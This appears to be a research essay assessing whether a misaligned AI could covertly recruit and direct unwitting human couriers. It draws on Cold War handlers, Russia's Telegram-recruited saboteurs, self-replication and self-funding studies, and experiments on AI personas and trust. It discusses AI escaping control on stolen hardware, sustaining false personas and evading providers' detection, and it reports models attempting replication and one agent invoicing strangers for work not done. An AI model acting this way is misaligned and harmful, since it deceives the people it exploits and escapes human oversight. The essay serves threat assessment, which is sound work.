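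The machines need not be powerful. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimated in October that small models may be only months away from copying themselves between cheap household devices, such as off-brand television boxes. The number of copies might take days to double, but no one could shut them all off from one central point. Small models could already do many of the steps, though they made mistakes when combining them. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR likewise expected more robust "rogue deployments", in which AI runs without its company's permission, to become substantially more plausible within months.

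All this evidence measures ability. AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. However, Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which over half the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines.

An AI running on stolen machines would have no hosting company to deal with and no bill to pay for computing, but it might struggle to run Harbour Documents from them. A model small enough for a television box may not be able to correspond as Mr Brandt for a year without contradicting itself, and a larger one needs hardware whose owner is more likely to notice the extra load. The AI would also still need money to pay Ilse's wages.

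### Whether an AI could pay its own way

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives a condition for an AI agent to support itself. Over some period, such as a week, its expected revenue must at least cover its running costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C$$

Revenue is $R$, and $C$ is the sum of five costs: running the model, outside tools, rented computers, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries. An AI that used intermediaries would also have to pay their wages. Even an agent that met the condition would still depend on a particular host or on an account tied to somebody's identity, and shutting down the machine would stop the agent however much money it had.

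So far, agents have done badly at earning money honestly. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven leading models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue and had spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on other purchases. One had sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Newer models did no better in an Andon Labs test described in Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). Three models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, ran five businesses each, with $1,000 in capital per business, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

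Three days is a very short time to judge a business, and many human founders would have failed too. Andon Labs also banned unsolicited sales messages, a rule that a misaligned AI might ignore. On the other hand, it gave each business a US bank account, so the models did not have to pass the identity checks that had been difficult for them in *RepliBench*. A few agents do earn something. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes agents that take commissions to cover their own running costs, but Bronsdon paid for the novelty of dealing with an AI, which Mr Brandt could hardly advertise. For now, an AI could more easily spend a budget from a person or company than earn one, and whoever provided the budget could stop paying.

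### A surviving copy and an officer who gets home

An officer who gets home brings what he knows in his head, which is why MI6 spent four months questioning Gordievsky after he reached Britain. A copy of a model's weights has the model's general abilities, but it would have no information about Ilse unless the AI had also copied its notes.

*Personality self-replicators* describes AI agents that consist of a few text files and run on an outside model. The files can be easier to copy than a model, and such an agent can move almost anywhere. But it stops working if every company that supplies a suitable model refuses to serve it.

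A copy with both the weights and the notes could write to Ilse the same afternoon in exactly Mr Brandt's style, which no replacement officer could do. But it could not copy the firm's bank account, and Ilse might read the message with a detective beside her. The notes would also be a danger, as East Germany's card index was to Rupp. Every extra copy of them would be another place where investigators might find a list of everyone the AI had used.

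The officer also doesn't need to hide once he is home. His service can wait five years and try again, while the copy has to keep paying for its machines or stealing new ones.

The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is the rate at which one model got another to start up and answer requests on an undefended machine. It is not the chance that an AI's operation would survive a police raid. To keep directing Ilse, an AI would also need its notes and money that nobody had frozen, and Ilse would still have to believe in Mr Brandt.

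## Handlers on the spot, and Russia's turn to remote recruits

Ilse has never met Mr Brandt, but the clerk who copies the ministry's papers sees his handler every month. The handler can notice things the clerk would leave out of a letter, such as that he has lost weight or keeps asking what would happen to his children. If the clerk says he wants to stop, the handler can spend an evening finding out whether he means it.

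In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA case officer, called persuasion a core skill of the job. An officer has to persuade a stranger to meet, then to become an agent, and then to keep handing over secrets. The table compares what a handler's other duties involve for the clerk, who knows he is spying, and for Ilse, who doesn't.

| What the handler does | For the clerk | For Ilse |
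|---|---|---|
| Judge character | Work out why he is spying and whether his nerves will last | Work out whether she is curious or talkative |
| Calm doubts | Talk to him about his fear of arrest | Explain the odd locker without making it seem odder |
| Train | Teach him how to avoid attention | Very little, because lessons in secrecy would alarm her |
| Check the work | Compare his papers with what other sources report | Confirm that the envelope arrived |
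| Notice that the other side has turned the agent | Look for changes in his manner and his reports | Notice that the police are now reading her messages |

Ilse needs less than the clerk does in most rows, though perhaps just as much reassurance.

Meetings are also dangerous, since anyone who follows the officer may find the agent. Mulligan wrote that prison is then the gentlest outcome for the agent. Officers traditionally took long, winding routes to check that nobody was following them. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 report by the American think tank SCSP, says that cameras now film the entire route, so an officer may give away the meeting place before arriving. If nobody meets the agent, the service loses what a handler could see and hear in person, but the police can't find the agent by following a handler.

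### Soviet agents run by radio

Soviet services directed agents they could not meet long before Telegram existed. *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (Riehle, 2026) described several Cold War examples. After the Second World War, the Soviets recruited Japanese prisoners of war, trained them in ideology and sent them home. Two of them, Masaji Shii and Masao Mitsuhashi, at first reported by radio. Both seemed to do well, and Moscow passed them to Yuriy Rastvorov, an intelligence officer who handled them in person in the early 1950s.

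Shii became a damaging Soviet agent after getting a job as a linguist with the US Army's Counter Intelligence Corps, whose work included catching such agents. Mitsuhashi was a double agent for the Americans. The Corps had learned that prisoners were being recruited and set up Project STITCH, in which it interviewed returned prisoners and turned some against their Soviet handlers.

Moscow gave both men an officer, which suggests it thought radio was not enough for a promising agent. But the officer apparently failed to notice that one of the two was working for the other side, so regular meetings do not always expose deception. Rastvorov then defected to the United States in 1954 with what he knew about his agents, which shows that a handler on the spot can betray an operation as well as protect it.

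The Soviets recruited West Germans who visited East Germany after the Berlin Wall went up, but some broke off contact once they were home. Moscow used "illegals", who live abroad under false identities without diplomatic cover, to find these people and put them back to work. If Ilse stopped answering, an AI could write again or pay somebody to visit her, but the visitor would then know that she existed and that someone was anxious to find her.

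Everyone in these stories knew that they were working for Moscow. Shii could accept contact by radio because he understood why his employer stayed out of sight, whereas Ilse would need an innocent explanation for never seeing hers. Such an explanation was probably much harder to provide in 1950 than today, when many people work for companies whose staff they have never met.

### Whether a machine could do the job

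Mulligan argued that human intelligence work will become more valuable as AI improves. Once every country can afford excellent satellite pictures and software to interpret them, any advantage will have to come from what only insiders know. If an adversary hides its real phone calls among ten times as many fake ones, a human source may be able to tell which are real. If deepfakes make electronic messages untrustworthy, officers and agents will have more reason to meet in person or leave things for each other in hidden places.

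These are reasons for a government to keep recruiting human sources. They don't show that an AI would be a bad handler, and Mulligan set aside covert action, which would include sabotage. He also conceded a good deal about AI's skill as a handler. He thought AI models already rival people at persuasion in specific, bounded settings. He cited a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expected it to do worse in the field. He suggested that CIA stations consider letting an "AI officer" have the first conversation with strangers who walk in offering secrets.

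His argument about trust is the most relevant to Ilse. He imagined a woman called Diane who hears a claim and must decide how far to believe it. She hears the sum of two parts, one correlated with the truth and the other pure persuasion, and can't separate them. The larger the persuasive part, the less she ought to change her mind. As AI gets better at tailoring messages to individuals, it may therefore become rational for people to put less trust in anything they don't hear face to face.

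Mulligan was describing how Diane ought to reason. If people did reason that way, being very persuasive would partly work against an AI, because they would discount its messages. But many people have accepted paid work from anonymous Telegram accounts since 2022, and there is little sign that they discounted the messages in this way.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) expected more from machines. It held workshops in 2025 with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry. Its report proposed a "digital case officer" that could hold hundreds of conversations with potential agents at once and remember every detail of its cover story. In the report's imagined 2028 example, a system called MARA identifies a discontented researcher at a foreign ministry and chats with them under a false identity for about a week. When the researcher offers a secure means of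 contact, a human officer posing as a corporate recruiter takes over and arranges a meeting.

The report is inconsistent about why the human is necessary. SCSP states in one passage that an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to make someone betray their country, but predicts in another that software able to read emotions will make people feel that the AI is "a particularly understanding friend or ally". SCSP presented no experiment that would settle the question.

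Many of its reasons for keeping people in charge are legal and moral. Somebody has to answer to Congress if an operation goes wrong, and a decent officer would refuse to exploit a personal tragedy that an AI might treat as an opportunity. A misaligned AI would not ask a human officer to approve its decisions, so these reasons don't show what it could or couldn't do.

SCSP also warned that an agent who discovers that the handler is a machine may feel betrayed and stop cooperating. The clerk might well react that way, because he has risked his freedom for someone he may think of as a friend. Ilse has only exchanged some polite emails about a locker. She might be frightened or merely annoyed, and Mr Brandt would have no friendship to appeal to when he tried to persuade her to continue.

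### The expulsions of Russian officers

Russia's experience since 2022 is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a spy service loses its handlers. Riehle (2024), in *The Ukraine war and the shift in Russian intelligence priorities*, reports that 34 countries, mostly in Europe, expelled more than 700 Russian embassy officials after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Two-thirds of the expulsions came within six weeks, which suggests that the countries already knew whom they wanted to remove.

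Some of the 700 may not have been spies, but Poland identified all 45 people it expelled in March 2022 as intelligence officers. The expulsions mainly hurt the foreign intelligence service (SVR) and military intelligence (widely known as the GRU). The security service (FSB) posts fewer officers to embassies and lost much less.

Recruiters relied heavily on the internet. Riehle wrote that the GRU contacted people in Poland through a Russian-language Telegram channel that advertised housing and jobs. One ad offered small sums for distributing propaganda against NATO. People recruited this way watched ports and placed cameras along railway lines. In Ukraine, the FSB approached a man in a closed pro-Russian chat group and asked whether he wanted to earn money by spotting targets for artillery. He replied, "How much do you pay?" The Estonian think tank ICDS (2025) reported that Telegram accounts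 for the vast majority of online recruitment.

Most of the expulsions of Russian officers happened in spring 2022, but the worst of the sabotage came later. Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe* gives 12 reported acts of Russia-linked arson and serious sabotage in 2023 and 34 in 2024. EBU's *Playing with fire* and Kyiv Post's *Russia Turns to Vulnerable Recruits as Europe Shuts Down Traditional Spy Networks* both roughly explain the new recruits as replacements for the lost officers, and the delay is a slight problem for that explanation. The services may have needed that long to build new networks. Or Moscow may have decided only later that it wanted arson attacks in Europe, in which case it might have hired arsonists even if its embassies had been fully staffed.

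The recruits also did different work. Riehle thought the expulsions and a wave of arrests had probably reduced Russia's access to strategic intelligence significantly. The people Russia then found online mostly watched railways, put up posters or set fire to things. CNA's *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025) describes a shift towards quantity, with anonymous recruitment and payment in cryptocurrency. Russia seems to have lost much of the work that depends on a patient officer and expanded the work that doesn't, which is a fairly good sign for an AI that needs only errands done but a bad one for an AI that needs somebody like the clerk.

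### What the known cases contain

Two think tanks, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC in Bratislava, published the fullest public count of sabotage in Europe, *Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, in 2025. It listed 110 acts and attempted acts between early 2022 and July 2025, according to *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025). The perpetrators carried out 89 of them, and the authorities foiled 21.

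That means 81% were carried out, but this isn't a useful success rate. Intelligence services don't announce every plot they stop, and there is no count of the people who ignored a recruiter's message or accepted a job and then did nothing.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. RUSI's *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia’s ‘Disposable Agents’* points out that police investigate a warehouse fire as arson, which can hide its connection to a wider campaign. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and the authorities seldom identified the culprits. According to Hvylya's *Why Russia’s civilian recruits are far harder to catch than professional spies*, civilian recruits leave few traces and are outside the networks that counterintelligence normally watches.

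An update, ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), raised the totals to 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators by February 2026. Of the 41 added incidents, 29 had happened before the second half of 2025, but the researchers learned of them only later. The Associated Press had separately identified at least 145 incidents, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit Disposable Saboteurs in Europe* (2026).

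About 95% of the 172 people had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. Money was the most important motive, even for most of those who sympathised with the Kremlin. Recruits often started with a simple task for very little pay, then got bigger tasks for more money, in some cases ending with arson or explosives. About 90% acted with at least one other person.

### How remote handlers managed without meetings

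A handler can learn from a small first task some of what he used to learn by meeting a recruit. NGL.media's *Puppets from the Telegram* describes a ring in Poland run by someone called "Andrii". A recruit named Yaroslav had to paint seven pieces of anti-war graffiti for $50 each. Andrii had never seen how Yaroslav behaved under pressure. For $350, he could learn whether Yaroslav followed instructions, but not whether he would keep quiet when the police came.

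Checking a recruit's work is harder at a distance. For OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), undercover journalists investigated a recruiter behind a Telegram account called "Privet Bot" ("Hi Bot"). The recruiter wanted a video of a practice run with a petrol bomb and promised cryptocurrency only after a mission. Mulligan noted that generative AI now lets anybody produce convincing false photographs and videos to support a story. A recruit could presumably fake video of a fire and still be paid.

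In Lithuania, a GRU network used a person instead. In September 2024, it attempted two arson attacks on a company that makes military equipment for Ukraine. In the second, according to ICCT, the attackers failed to set the equipment alight. The network also sent a Cuban citizen to assess the damage. It evidently did not want to rely entirely on the arsonists' account, but the inspector didn't have to be an intelligence officer.

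Remote handlers also had trouble controlling events as they happened. Dylan Earl, a 21-year-old petty criminal, made contact through Telegram channels linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner, then recruited four other young men to burn down a London warehouse. His fee was £9,000, but The Moscow Times reported that he received less because he did not wait for his handlers' final confirmation. They could punish him afterwards, but that would not have undone a fire set on the wrong night.

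Some training also continued in person. ICCT described a group of 11 Serbians, arrested in September 2025, whom investigators linked to several stunts meant to inflame ethnic and religious tension in France and Germany. They had left pigs' heads outside mosques and thrown green paint over Jewish sites. A twelfth Serbian had reportedly trained them in Serbia before they travelled.

### The people between the officer and the recruit

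Many recruits had somebody near them who did part of a handler's job. One well-documented example is the operation to paint red handprints on the Holocaust memorial in Paris in 2024, in which War on the Rocks, an American defence website, found a very traditional hierarchy. A man named Ivanov, who was on the spot, appears to have coordinated the others and handled logistics while keeping in regular contact over Telegram with a remote case officer.

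Rekawek (2025), the lead researcher on the ICCT and GLOBSEC project, made a similar point in *Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus*, a set of slides from a December 2025 talk. The slides follow "Online and via telegram" with a "but" and list intermediaries whose task was to build networks. The Moscow Times reported that former Wagner operatives also found recruits. Friends and relatives recruited one another. Even Andrii, who gave his orders online, sent Yaroslav's bitcoins through another recruit, Maksym Lega.

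*Russia's low-level agents* (2026), a study by Bart Schuurman of Leiden University, used social network analysis to examine how 145 low-level agents were connected, and found that their networks were hierarchical and compartmentalised. According to the university's summary, *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) found that intelligence officers seem to work through handlers and intermediaries so that Moscow can deny involvement, which is the purpose of a cutout.

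The officers did not always keep to their own arrangement. Schuurman found that inconsistent security sometimes exposed direct links between them and the people doing the work. An earlier version of the study, *Russia's disposable agents* (Schuurman, 2025), attributed these lapses to both GRU and FSB officers.

Working over Telegram did not keep the GRU hidden either. Roonemaa and Grozev (2025) spent six months with partner news organisations investigating sabotage operations that the GRU had directed through the app. When they sent questions to the Lithuanian authorities before publication, the authorities responded by publicly naming three of the suspects. An AI might follow its security rules more consistently than tired officers do, although AI managers have also had lapses.

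Intermediaries also had trust that a stranger writing from a new account would lack. Ukrainian refugees from territory now under Russian occupation often heard from someone they had known before the war, who had stayed behind and was working for the GRU. An AI could impersonate a former neighbour, but it would have to answer questions about a shared past, and the refugee might ring the neighbour's sister to check.

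### Who knew that they were working for Russia

ICCT divided the 172 people into overlapping types, and awareness varied greatly from type to type. It gave no total for how many were unwitting.

Eleven were under 18 and another fourteen were between 18 and 21. Many were in difficult circumstances. Some, for example, were refugees from Ukraine who had arrived without their parents and had no steady income. Recruiters approached them on TikTok and Telegram under false pretences and reportedly presented some tasks as challenges to collect information or deliver items. The recruits often did not know who the real client was.

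At the other extreme, 26 people had clear pro-Kremlin views, and ICCT called them "believers". All but one knew that they were acting for Russian intelligence. Some had approached the services themselves, and most still accepted payment, often several thousand euros. Earl's group belongs in this category, as does Dieter S., who planned attacks on NATO bases and railways in Germany and had stayed in touch with his former commander from a Russian-backed militia in eastern Ukraine.

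Recruiters also used false flags. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the target house. In Britain, a network of Russian-backed channels posed as right-wing extremists after the 2024 riots and offered £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. Someone who responded could sincerely support the cause while being mistaken about who they were working for. Such a recruit has a motive beyond money to keep going and no obvious reason to ask who is paying.

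Long chains could hide the principal just as well. *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus* quotes the first ICCT and GLOBSEC report's description of court records in which one assignment passed through at least five intermediaries. The person who received it was 21 and deep in debt, and had "no knowledge of the wider context". It's unclear how much the intermediaries knew.

Even recruits who guess correctly that Russia is behind a job may know little else. Hans-Jakob Schindler, quoted in the Counter Extremism Project's *Low-level agents in Germany* (2025), said that people hired for a single purpose have little understanding of how Russian intelligence is organised. They could not tell the police much about the service, even if they wanted to.

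Very few of these people resemble Ilse, because somebody who burns a van for cryptocurrency knows it's a crime. The nearest matches are probably the teenagers who delivered items or collected information without realising it mattered. ICCT did not report how long any of them went on before they realised, so the Russian cases are much better evidence that remote recruiters can find unwitting people than that they can keep them unaware.

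### Whether the recruits are disposable

Press reports often say that a service uses these recruits once and then abandons them. Blackburn wrote that the foreign operators discard them after a mission and rarely use them again. The May 2026 RUSI comment called them "cannon fodder". If that were generally true, hardly any of the relationships would have lasted, and the Russian cases would be of little use for judging a long arrangement.

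Kevin Riehle, an intelligence scholar at Brunel University of London, rejected the word "disposable". He argued that Soviet services never recruited agents to throw them away, because an arrest wastes the effort spent on the agent and alerts the other side to the methods used. Services gave new recruits simple assignments in the hope that some would become productive agents, as Shii did, and treated even those who later failed as if they might succeed.

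Riehle also gave the example of the KGB, which during the Cold War recruited hundreds of sabotage agents around the world to help plan attacks on Western infrastructure and carry them out if war came. Some were local criminals, and others worked at the places the KGB wanted to attack. They began with simple observations, and some progressed beyond that. Riehle thought that Telegram has replaced the radio but the idea is the same, and he worried that officials who dismiss today's recruits as disposable will overlook the ones who are getting better at the job.

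Schuurman's figures give this objection some support. More than a third of the 145 people took part in several operations, and more than a quarter worked in more than one country. The 2025 version of the study used the term "disposable agents" in its title, while the 2026 version uses "low-level agents". ICCT's finding that pay and difficulty often rose together also fits Riehle's account.

The share of all Russian recruits who get a second job could be higher or lower than "a third". Someone arrested after a first fire cannot set another, which lowers the figure. Someone who takes on six jobs gives the police six chances to make an arrest, and so may be more likely to appear in the data. People who did one job and were never identified are missing from the data. Nobody knows which of these effects is largest.

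The two sides are also talking about slightly different things. Riehle was mainly writing about what a service hopes for when it recruits someone, while the people who say "disposable" are often describing what the service does when the recruit gets into trouble. A service might use a man five times and still do nothing for him after his arrest. For the comparison with an AI, the reuse matters more, because it shows that people will take a series of jobs from a handler they may never have met, even though many of them knew the work was criminal.

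### What Russia still had

The expulsions removed officers from embassies, but the services kept their home territory and their budget, and could afford to lose money on recruits who did nothing. The embassies also remained useful in some ways. The first ICCT and GLOBSEC report noted that the Russian embassy in Vienna had reportedly commissioned and paid the killers of Maxim Kuzminov, a Russian pilot who had defected to Ukraine.

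The Russian state could also offer recruits things that no freelancer on Telegram could. ICCT found several cases in which criminals wanted or convicted in Russia suddenly disappeared from the wanted lists and turned up in Europe as saboteurs. In November 2025, three Ukrainians blew up a railway line in eastern Poland and went straight back to Belarus, where the Polish police could not follow. An AI acting for itself could not take anyone off a wanted list or arrange refuge in another country.

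Russia was also willing to accept a good deal of exposure. If the police arrest an arsonist the next morning, the warehouse has still burned down, and the headlines may help frighten the countries that support Ukraine. Moscow denies involvement and its services recruit somebody else. A misaligned AI that is hiding from its developer can't accept as much exposure, because a courier's arrest could lead investigators to the accounts and servers it needs to keep running.

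But the data may make remote direction look less durable than it is. ICCT counted sabotage and similar attacks, and Schuurman studied people already identified as connected to Russia. A woman who carried an envelope between two cities every week for three years would not appear in either dataset unless someone discovered the operation. The least noticeable arrangements are the most relevant to Ilse and the most likely to be missing from the data.

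An assessor is most likely to misread the 95% figure. It means that nearly all the known perpetrators had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence, not that they worked alone from instructions on a phone. About 90% had at least one companion, and some had a supervisor like Ivanov. The Russian cases are decent evidence that a principal can get simple jobs done without its own officers on the spot. An AI would still have to find someone like Ivanov, and that person would probably want to know who they were working for.

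## What an AI might add: constant attention, many personas and low cost

Russia's services have too few officers to assign one to every teenager they pay on Telegram. An AI would not have this shortage. It could write to Ilse as Mr Brandt and to a courier in another city as someone else, and answer both within seconds at any hour. This would clearly help it employ more people, but it is less certain that Ilse would take longer to realise what she was carrying.

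### Attention and its price

Figures on how many agents one case officer handles are scarce. East Germany's Stasi had about 250,000 full-time staff and 600,000 informers between 1950 and 1989, or 2.4 informers per employee. Many employees did not run informers, so those who did had more than 2.4 each on average. Still, the ratio suggests how much staff it takes to look after people individually.

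SCSP thought its digital case officer could keep up friendly small talk with hundreds of contacts for months, but offered no measurements. Organised crime is a better comparison. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from "romance-baiting" scams. Workers, many of them trafficked, befriend strangers by text for weeks, and senior staff then talk the victims into fake investments. One worker keeps dozens of conversations going at once, so people can already manage that many if they have scripts and losing most of the targets is acceptable.

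All 34 insiders in the later interviews, from late 2024 onwards, reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. But insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model to do the job.

This example uses invented round numbers to show when the price matters. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens (words or parts of words) it reads and $25 per million it writes. To answer Ilse, it rereads 10,000 tokens of notes and old messages for 5 cents, then writes 1,000 tokens, mostly reasoning she never sees, for 2.5 cents. Ten replies a week cost 75 cents. Suppose also that Ilse earns $100 a week, and that a human officer costs $150,000 a year and looks after ten people like her.

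| Cost per year | Human handler | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse's wages | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Attention to Ilse | $15,000 | $39 |
| Total | $20,200 | $5,239 |

The AI's attention is almost 400 times cheaper than an officer's, but the whole arrangement is only about four times cheaper because Ilse still has to be paid. An error in the model price would hardly matter, since even at ten times the price, the messages would cost less than a tenth of what she earns. The comparison depends more on the officer's cost. An officer who managed a hundred couriers by email would cost only $1,500 per courier, and the total with the AI would then be only about a fifth lower than with the officer.

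The calculation is different for scammers because their targets bring in money and need far more messages. At these prices, using a model to send 20 replies a day to each of a worker's 30 victims would cost $45 a day. That may well be more than a syndicate spends on a captive worker. The advantage should shift towards models as they get cheaper, and Gressel and colleagues expected it to.

Constant attention could also help to keep Ilse unaware. Suppose she writes on a Sunday night about the guard who questioned her. An officer with a hundred couriers might not read the message until Tuesday, by which time she has told her sister. An AI could reply at once, drawing on everything she had written. But it would learn only what she chose to write, and it could not always reply so quickly if it were posing as a person. When Gressel and colleagues built an agent to do that, they made it less available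 than it could have been, because no real person is available all the time.

### Experiments on trust

That agent took part in the longest controlled comparison of this kind. Gressel and colleagues told volunteers they would text with two people for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a human with six hours of training in the scammers' methods, and the other was the agent, which ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished.

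Those 22 participants trusted the AI more than the human partner. The difference in overall trust scores was statistically significant (p = 0.007), and participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. When the AI asked, 46% agreed (roughly ten people), compared with 18% (roughly four) when the human asked.

Several things could have widened that gap. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, using different pretexts, so some people may simply have preferred one app. The human partners chatted as part of their regular jobs. They lacked a scammer's months of practice, and nobody was threatening them. Participants praised the AI as a good listener, and one called it "almost addictive", so the experiment may have measured attention as much as persuasion. A human handler with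 only one or two people might have done better.

A larger study had a mixed result for Ilse's kind of work. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran two randomised trials with 492 students in Germany. Each student exchanged written answers with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes, then rated how close they felt on a nine-point scale. Either a language model or a human had written the partner's answers beforehand. When students thought their partner was human and discussed personal, emotional questions, they felt closer to the AI (4.48 on average) than to real humans (3.85). The AI's answers revealed more about its invented characters, which seemed to encourage closeness.

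For small talk, the AI averaged 3.82 and the humans 4.33, a difference that could have been due to chance. Messages about lockers and train times are closer to small talk. If the AI confided in Ilse about its childhood, it might win her affection, but she might also wonder why the man at Harbour Documents was telling her this. The advantage would matter more with someone like the clerk, who may want a friend.

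Both experiments used models that were old by the end of 2026. Kleinert and colleagues generated their answers with Google's PaLM 2 in February 2024. Newer models may well do better, but a test that lasts 15 minutes or a week would still have the same limits.

### What people did with their doubts

The most useful evidence on whether people stay unaware comes from participants in the week-long study who became suspicious. They briefly wondered whether their partner was an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all decided it was human. One asked directly, accepted the agent's claim to be typing between work projects, and became more convinced than before. The agent once forgot a participant's name and once introduced itself again, and people readily accepted its apology for being forgetful.

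SCSP wrote that an AI "never forgets a detail", but this one did, and it hardly mattered. People seem to expect small lapses from each other, so a single mistake by Mr Brandt probably wouldn't alarm Ilse.

But when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight bias, in which people who know the answer reinterpret odd moments as obvious signs. That can explain why participants felt they should have known, but not fully why they were right, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. They must have noticed real differences during the week but lacked a reason to think about them.

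This suggests that Ilse's ignorance could end suddenly. She might overlook strange things about Mr Brandt for a year, then read a news story about a courier whose employer turned out to be an AI and realise within a minute that hers is too. The experiment's participants had an easier task than she would, because they knew that one partner had to be a machine and had a human to compare it with. Even after realising, she would know only that her employer was a machine, and might still think the envelopes held contracts.

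If Ilse did find out, she might not mind very much. Kleinert and colleagues told some students from the start that their partner was an AI. Average closeness was lower with that label (3.72 against 4.17), but it still grew during the conversation. But Ilse would have discovered a lie, which these students had not.

### More than one persona

Separate identities keep couriers apart, which limits the damage if one of them becomes aware. If Ilse goes to the police, she can describe only Mr Brandt and not the "Ms Lund" who instructs someone in another city. The identities can also vouch for each other, which might keep a courier unaware for longer. If Ilse doubts Mr Brandt, she might ring or write to the accounts department, where a "colleague" confirms that he has worked there for years.

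Several studies suggest that individual personas can be convincing. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Finnish judges chatted in 36 games and tried to tell whether they were talking to a human or a model. Their final answers were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to be difficult for the model.

Group conversations are a harder test of whether an AI can pass as human. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) showed 203 people pairs of online discussions, one real and one written entirely by AI, and they picked the real one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those people only read the discussions. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people joined live group discussions with AI agents and could identify them with high confidence. The agents wrote much longer messages than the humans.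 The AI may therefore be less likely to be detected if Ilse writes once to an invented accounts department than if she takes part in a lively staff chat.

A persona also has to stay consistent. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The characters' knowledge, style and consistency gradually got worse, and the models slid back towards their ordinary manner, even though the conversations were well within the length they could process. The effect was stronger when users wanted practical help, such as a recipe, than when they asked the character about itself.

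Ilse's messages are practical, so the Mr Brandt persona might fade in the same way. But he is supposed to be a polite office manager, so starting to sound like an AI assistant would be much less noticeable in him than in a vampire.

Such drift also seems easy to correct. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 23 models kept their normal assistant manner after a long programming session. Seventeen drifted noticeably, often early in the session, but one short reminder restored nearly all the models tested with it. Developers had trained that manner into the models, so it was not a cover identity, but training can help with invented identities too. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that small models given such training were at least as consistent in longer dialogues as in short ones. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated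 public meetings and measured how recognisable each speaker remained. Additional training reduced the average change between early and late turns from 0.128 to 0.080, though it helped in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

None of these tests ran for months of real time. A hundred rounds in one sitting test how well an AI handles a long text, whereas Ilse could write in November about something Mr Brandt told her in March. Good notes should be enough for most of that remembering. The week-long study comes closest to testing this, but it covered far less time.

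### What the personas would share

Ilse and the other courier may know nothing about each other, but an investigator can look at records that neither of them sees. If the same bank account pays forty couriers, the investigator can get all forty names with one court order. An AI can invent forty employers in a few minutes, but these offer less protection against the police than separate bank accounts would, and opening those accounts means passing identity checks that were difficult for models in AISI's tests.

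The same model would also write every persona's messages. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters become more like the model's default voice over time, which implies that Mr Brandt and Ms Lund would slowly become more like each other. They would make similar mistakes too. If the model is wrong about customs rules, both might give the same wrong answer, and a journalist who noticed it in one set of messages could search for it in others. A human service is partly protected from this because its officers write differently and misremember different things.

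People in conversation don't necessarily notice such patterns. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a game in Italy in which players questioned two AI agents and tried to identify the one instructed to deceive them. Over 415 sessions, they were right 56.6% of the time, little better than chance. Yet the deceptive agent consistently gave shorter, vaguer and less helpful answers. An analyst comparing hundreds of conversations could find these differences even though the players didn't.

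Software that checks messages one at a time may also miss them. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations through filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. The filters flagged some, but every flag was a false alarm over an innocent remark. Messages to Ilse would look even more ordinary. Detection would have to rely on patterns across many messages or on connections between accounts. Model providers are well placed to see these connections, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported closing groups of false accounts that they traced to one operator. An AI running on stolen machines would avoid that scrutiny.

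Old data adds to the risk. SCSP pointed out that surveillance data can be stored indefinitely, so a trace that seemed harmless at the time may expose an officer's alias years later. An AI's persona could be exposed in the same way. Ms Lund may have retired in 2027, but her messages would still be on her courier's phone when the police identified Mr Brandt in 2029.

### How far the cyberattack evidence applies

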